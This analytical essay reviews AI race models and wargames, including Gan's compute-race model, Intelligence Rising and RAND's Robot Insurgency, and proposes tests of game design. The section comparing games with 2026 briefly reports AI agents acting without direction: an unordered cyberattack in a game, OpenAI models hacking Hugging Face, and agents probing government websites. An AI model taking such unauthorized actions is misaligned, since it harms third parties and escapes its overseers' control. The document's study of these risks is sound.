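*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a takeoff that runs from the automated coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Compute doubles every six months, and by the end AI makes research ten times as productive for the same compute. Each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to use to make AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three.

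When the three laboratories race, each uses half its compute for this research, takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The rule that would be best for all three together cuts the share to 0.06%, stretches takeoff to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 6%. This nearly halts the research at first, but by the end of takeoff the stock of chips is about 2,900 times larger, so 0.06% of it is more than all the compute a laboratory had at the start. Milder restraint achieves much less. Cutting the share from 50% to 25% delays the end of takeoff by only about four months.

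One laboratory acting alone also achieves little. If it adopts the 0.06% share, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. This reduction is about a quarter of what a rule that binds everyone would achieve.

Gan also varied the takeoff speed. Doubling the racing takeoff to 36 months changes little, and the common rule then stretches it to 84 months. But if the racing takeoff is shorter than about 13 months, a 50% share is not stable at any strength of competition. The same total danger falls within fewer months, so finishing sooner avoids more of it. In a nine-month takeoff, a laboratory whose rivals spend half their compute on research would do better either to race at full speed or to almost stop. A simulation run only at 18 months would not show this change in behaviour.

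Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from an AI Futures Project example, so neither is a finding. Gan then sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories choose the 50% share. The model's results are the size of the gap between racing and coordination and how other changes affect that gap.

Two further assumptions matter a great deal: that AI makes capability research ten times as productive, and that it doesn't help with safety research, which builds up at a steady rate per month. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the related argument that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. This argument is right if safety research keeps its old pace, but much weaker if AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a two-player race model, also fixes the rate of safety learning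 in advance, and lists this among its limitations.

The other assumption is that each month of lead improves a laboratory's odds by the same factor, about 1.08, however much progress that month contains. When Gan refits the model to the 36-month takeoff, each month of lead becomes worth slightly more. We would probably expect it to be worth less, because each month now contains less progress. A designer who borrowed this model would do better to base the odds on the gap in capability rather than the lead in months.

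All these models also need a value for each way the race could end. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers lack even clear frameworks for thinking about what happens if AI keeps designing better AI. If so, the payoffs are guesses, and a slightly different guess can change a model's result from a race to a pause.

### What the rules decide and what players add

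In a game, the rules mostly determine who wins and how soon. The bargains, misunderstandings and hesitation come from the players, and no equation specifies them. In practice, these two kinds of result are often mixed together.

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that governments in the game nationalise AI companies more easily in China than in the United States. But an American team that tries it has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Much of this result therefore comes from the designers' assumptions. Those assumptions may well be right, but the result isn't independent evidence for them.

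Cheating on agreements is harder to interpret. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, at least one party usually broke the agreement. The players made that decision, but the facilitator had asked each party in secret whether it would comply or defect and had indicated how easy defecting would be, which may have given some players the idea.

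Players also bring their own assumptions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually acted as one team, although nobody had told them to. Since most players were European or American, this may reflect their ideas about China rather than its actual behavior. The facilitators doubt that players who feel confident in a role necessarily play it accurately. They found that even Americans struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president.

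*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on how people behave in a race. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid unsafe kind. The maximum risk from unsafe choices was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had planned in advance to test for a difference between these risk levels, but the data did not support one. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe choices. If that holds more widely, it casts doubt on race models in which the level of danger decides whether players race. However, the risk in the experiment fell only on the person who took it, while an AI catastrophe would affect everyone.

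### Are games good evidence?

Most AI games have too few runs to show how often anything happens, even within the game. All four groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency wanted to attack the rogue AI. Even if only 47% of such groups would want to attack, the chance that all four would is about one in twenty. More runs would help with this, but not with the problem of players who all come from similar circles. All five of Intelligence Rising's conference games, for example, were held at effective altruism events, where concern about AI risk is common.

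Designers who run their own games can be drawn toward dramatic outcomes, because a last-minute theft or a failed safety roll is more engaging and memorable than a takeoff that fizzles out. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising report that a single game can greatly change people's beliefs and make transformative AI seem possible. That makes the game an effective teaching tool, but a game with badly wrong rules could be just as persuasive.

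Agreement between simulations can also mislead. Gan's race model and the AI Futures Project's exercise both draw on the Project's forecasts, so a match between their results would be weak evidence about the real world.

Defenders of wargaming reply that critics judge games by the wrong standard. Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, writes that professional designers investigate processes more than results, and that a game's ending may mean less than what happens during it. She also counts grudges, favouritism and forgetfulness as strengths, because real leaders have them too. This is a good defence of studying how a negotiation broke down, but it doesn't justify citing the number of games that ended in disaster.

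The forum post *Wargaming AGI Development* concedes that games about AGI have no predictive power yet, because nobody has a good enough model to build into them, but values them for producing concrete situations that people can compare with their theories. The post describes a military course in which students replayed the war between Athens and Sparta. Four of the five Athenian teams attacked Syracuse, although they knew the real attack had been a disaster. Each explained that Athens needed a second source of wheat in case Persia cut off the first. The exercise couldn't establish why the Athenians really attacked, but it revealed a reasonable motive that the students' teacher had not considered. A game about takeoff could similarly reveal why a sensible government might refuse to pause AI development.

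### Comparing games with 2026

Some events of 2026 resemble events in these games. In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one team championed AI safety. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development. As Fudenberg and Koh recount, other AI leaders soon supported him, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, published in 2025, AI agents carry out a cyberattack that nobody ordered. Cohen mentions a real case from 2026 in which OpenAI models, acting without direction, hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

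The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September, fits the pattern of reactive governments in Intelligence Rising fairly well. Its terms include internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race because it leaves companies free to choose how much research they do. This conclusion follows almost directly from how Gan represents the accord in the model, so the result doesn't test what the accord will do.

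Other events fit less well. Google is the only one of the six signatories (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) listed as a team by Gruetzemacher and colleagues. They also thought that pausing before AGI led to better endings but was perhaps less realistic. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. This was a real pause for safety, but one company stopping after an incident is different from rivals agreeing to wait until they can verify their systems.

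Axios reported in the same month that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence. In Intelligence Rising, talks often began near the end of the game, under time pressure, and usually failed to satisfy both sides. Nobody can yet tell whether the real talks have started early or late, because that depends on when takeoff comes.

Even when a game's outcome clearly matches real events, the match may be weak evidence that the game is accurate. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a game captures how governments behave. If reactive policy was 80% likely if the game was right and 60% likely if it was wrong, seeing it raises that chance only from 50% to 57%. The facilitators point out that governments were slow to regulate cars and social media too. A specific, surprising prediction that came true would be much stronger evidence. If an event was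 40% likely if the game was right and 5% likely otherwise, seeing it would raise the chance from 50% to 89%. To judge the game's record fairly, designers would have to write such predictions down beforehand and include the ones that failed.

These events don't show how fast takeoff would be, because companies could pause, and governments could sign accords or open talks, whether takeoff took six months or twenty years.

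### Testing a design

Game designers can start by publishing the growth rule, including the resources each advance requires, what it adds to later research, how long a turn lasts, and when the facilitator may overrule the result. Sarma and colleagues want independent researchers to challenge the core assumptions of influential takeoff models, publish how sensitive the results are to those assumptions, and compare predictions with events. Researchers should examine games the same way. Gan sets a good example by providing a browser version of the race model and reporting the takeoff lengths at which the calibration breaks down.

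Anyone who has the rules can run the game without human players, using a simple program that makes each team's moves at random or follows a fixed plan. If companies still outpace governments in nearly every run, the rules are enough to produce that result. Cohen doubts that language models could ever replace human players, but this test doesn't need realistic players. Two facilitators could also judge the same written moves separately, which would show how much the outcome depends on who runs the game.

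The most useful experiment would run one scenario at several speeds. *Wargaming AGI Development* describes military games that do something similar, with one group playing with current weapons and another with new ones. A faster takeoff changes two things, however. AI improves more between moves, and players get fewer moves before the end. A designer could separate these effects with three versions:

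| Version | Length of takeoff | Moves per team |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Three years | 12 |
| Fast | Nine months | 3 |
| Fast, with shorter turns | Nine months | 12 |

If players in the third version do about as well as those in the first, then a shortage of moves caused the poor results in the second. If they do as badly as those in the second, the speed itself is the more likely cause.

Such an experiment needs many games. Suppose players reach a lasting agreement in 60% of slow games and 20% of fast ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a designer would need about 23 games at each speed, or 46 in total. That is more than Intelligence Rising's facilitators covered in almost four years, but RAND ran 52 of its short exercises in about one year.

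The designer could also draw the pace at random from a published range before each game and keep it secret from the players. This would prevent the designer from choosing the speed that makes the best story. Players would have to act without knowing how many turns remained, as real governments and companies do. Companies in Intelligence Rising tend to leave safety research until late, and a hidden pace would show whether they would start it earlier if they didn't know when the game would end.
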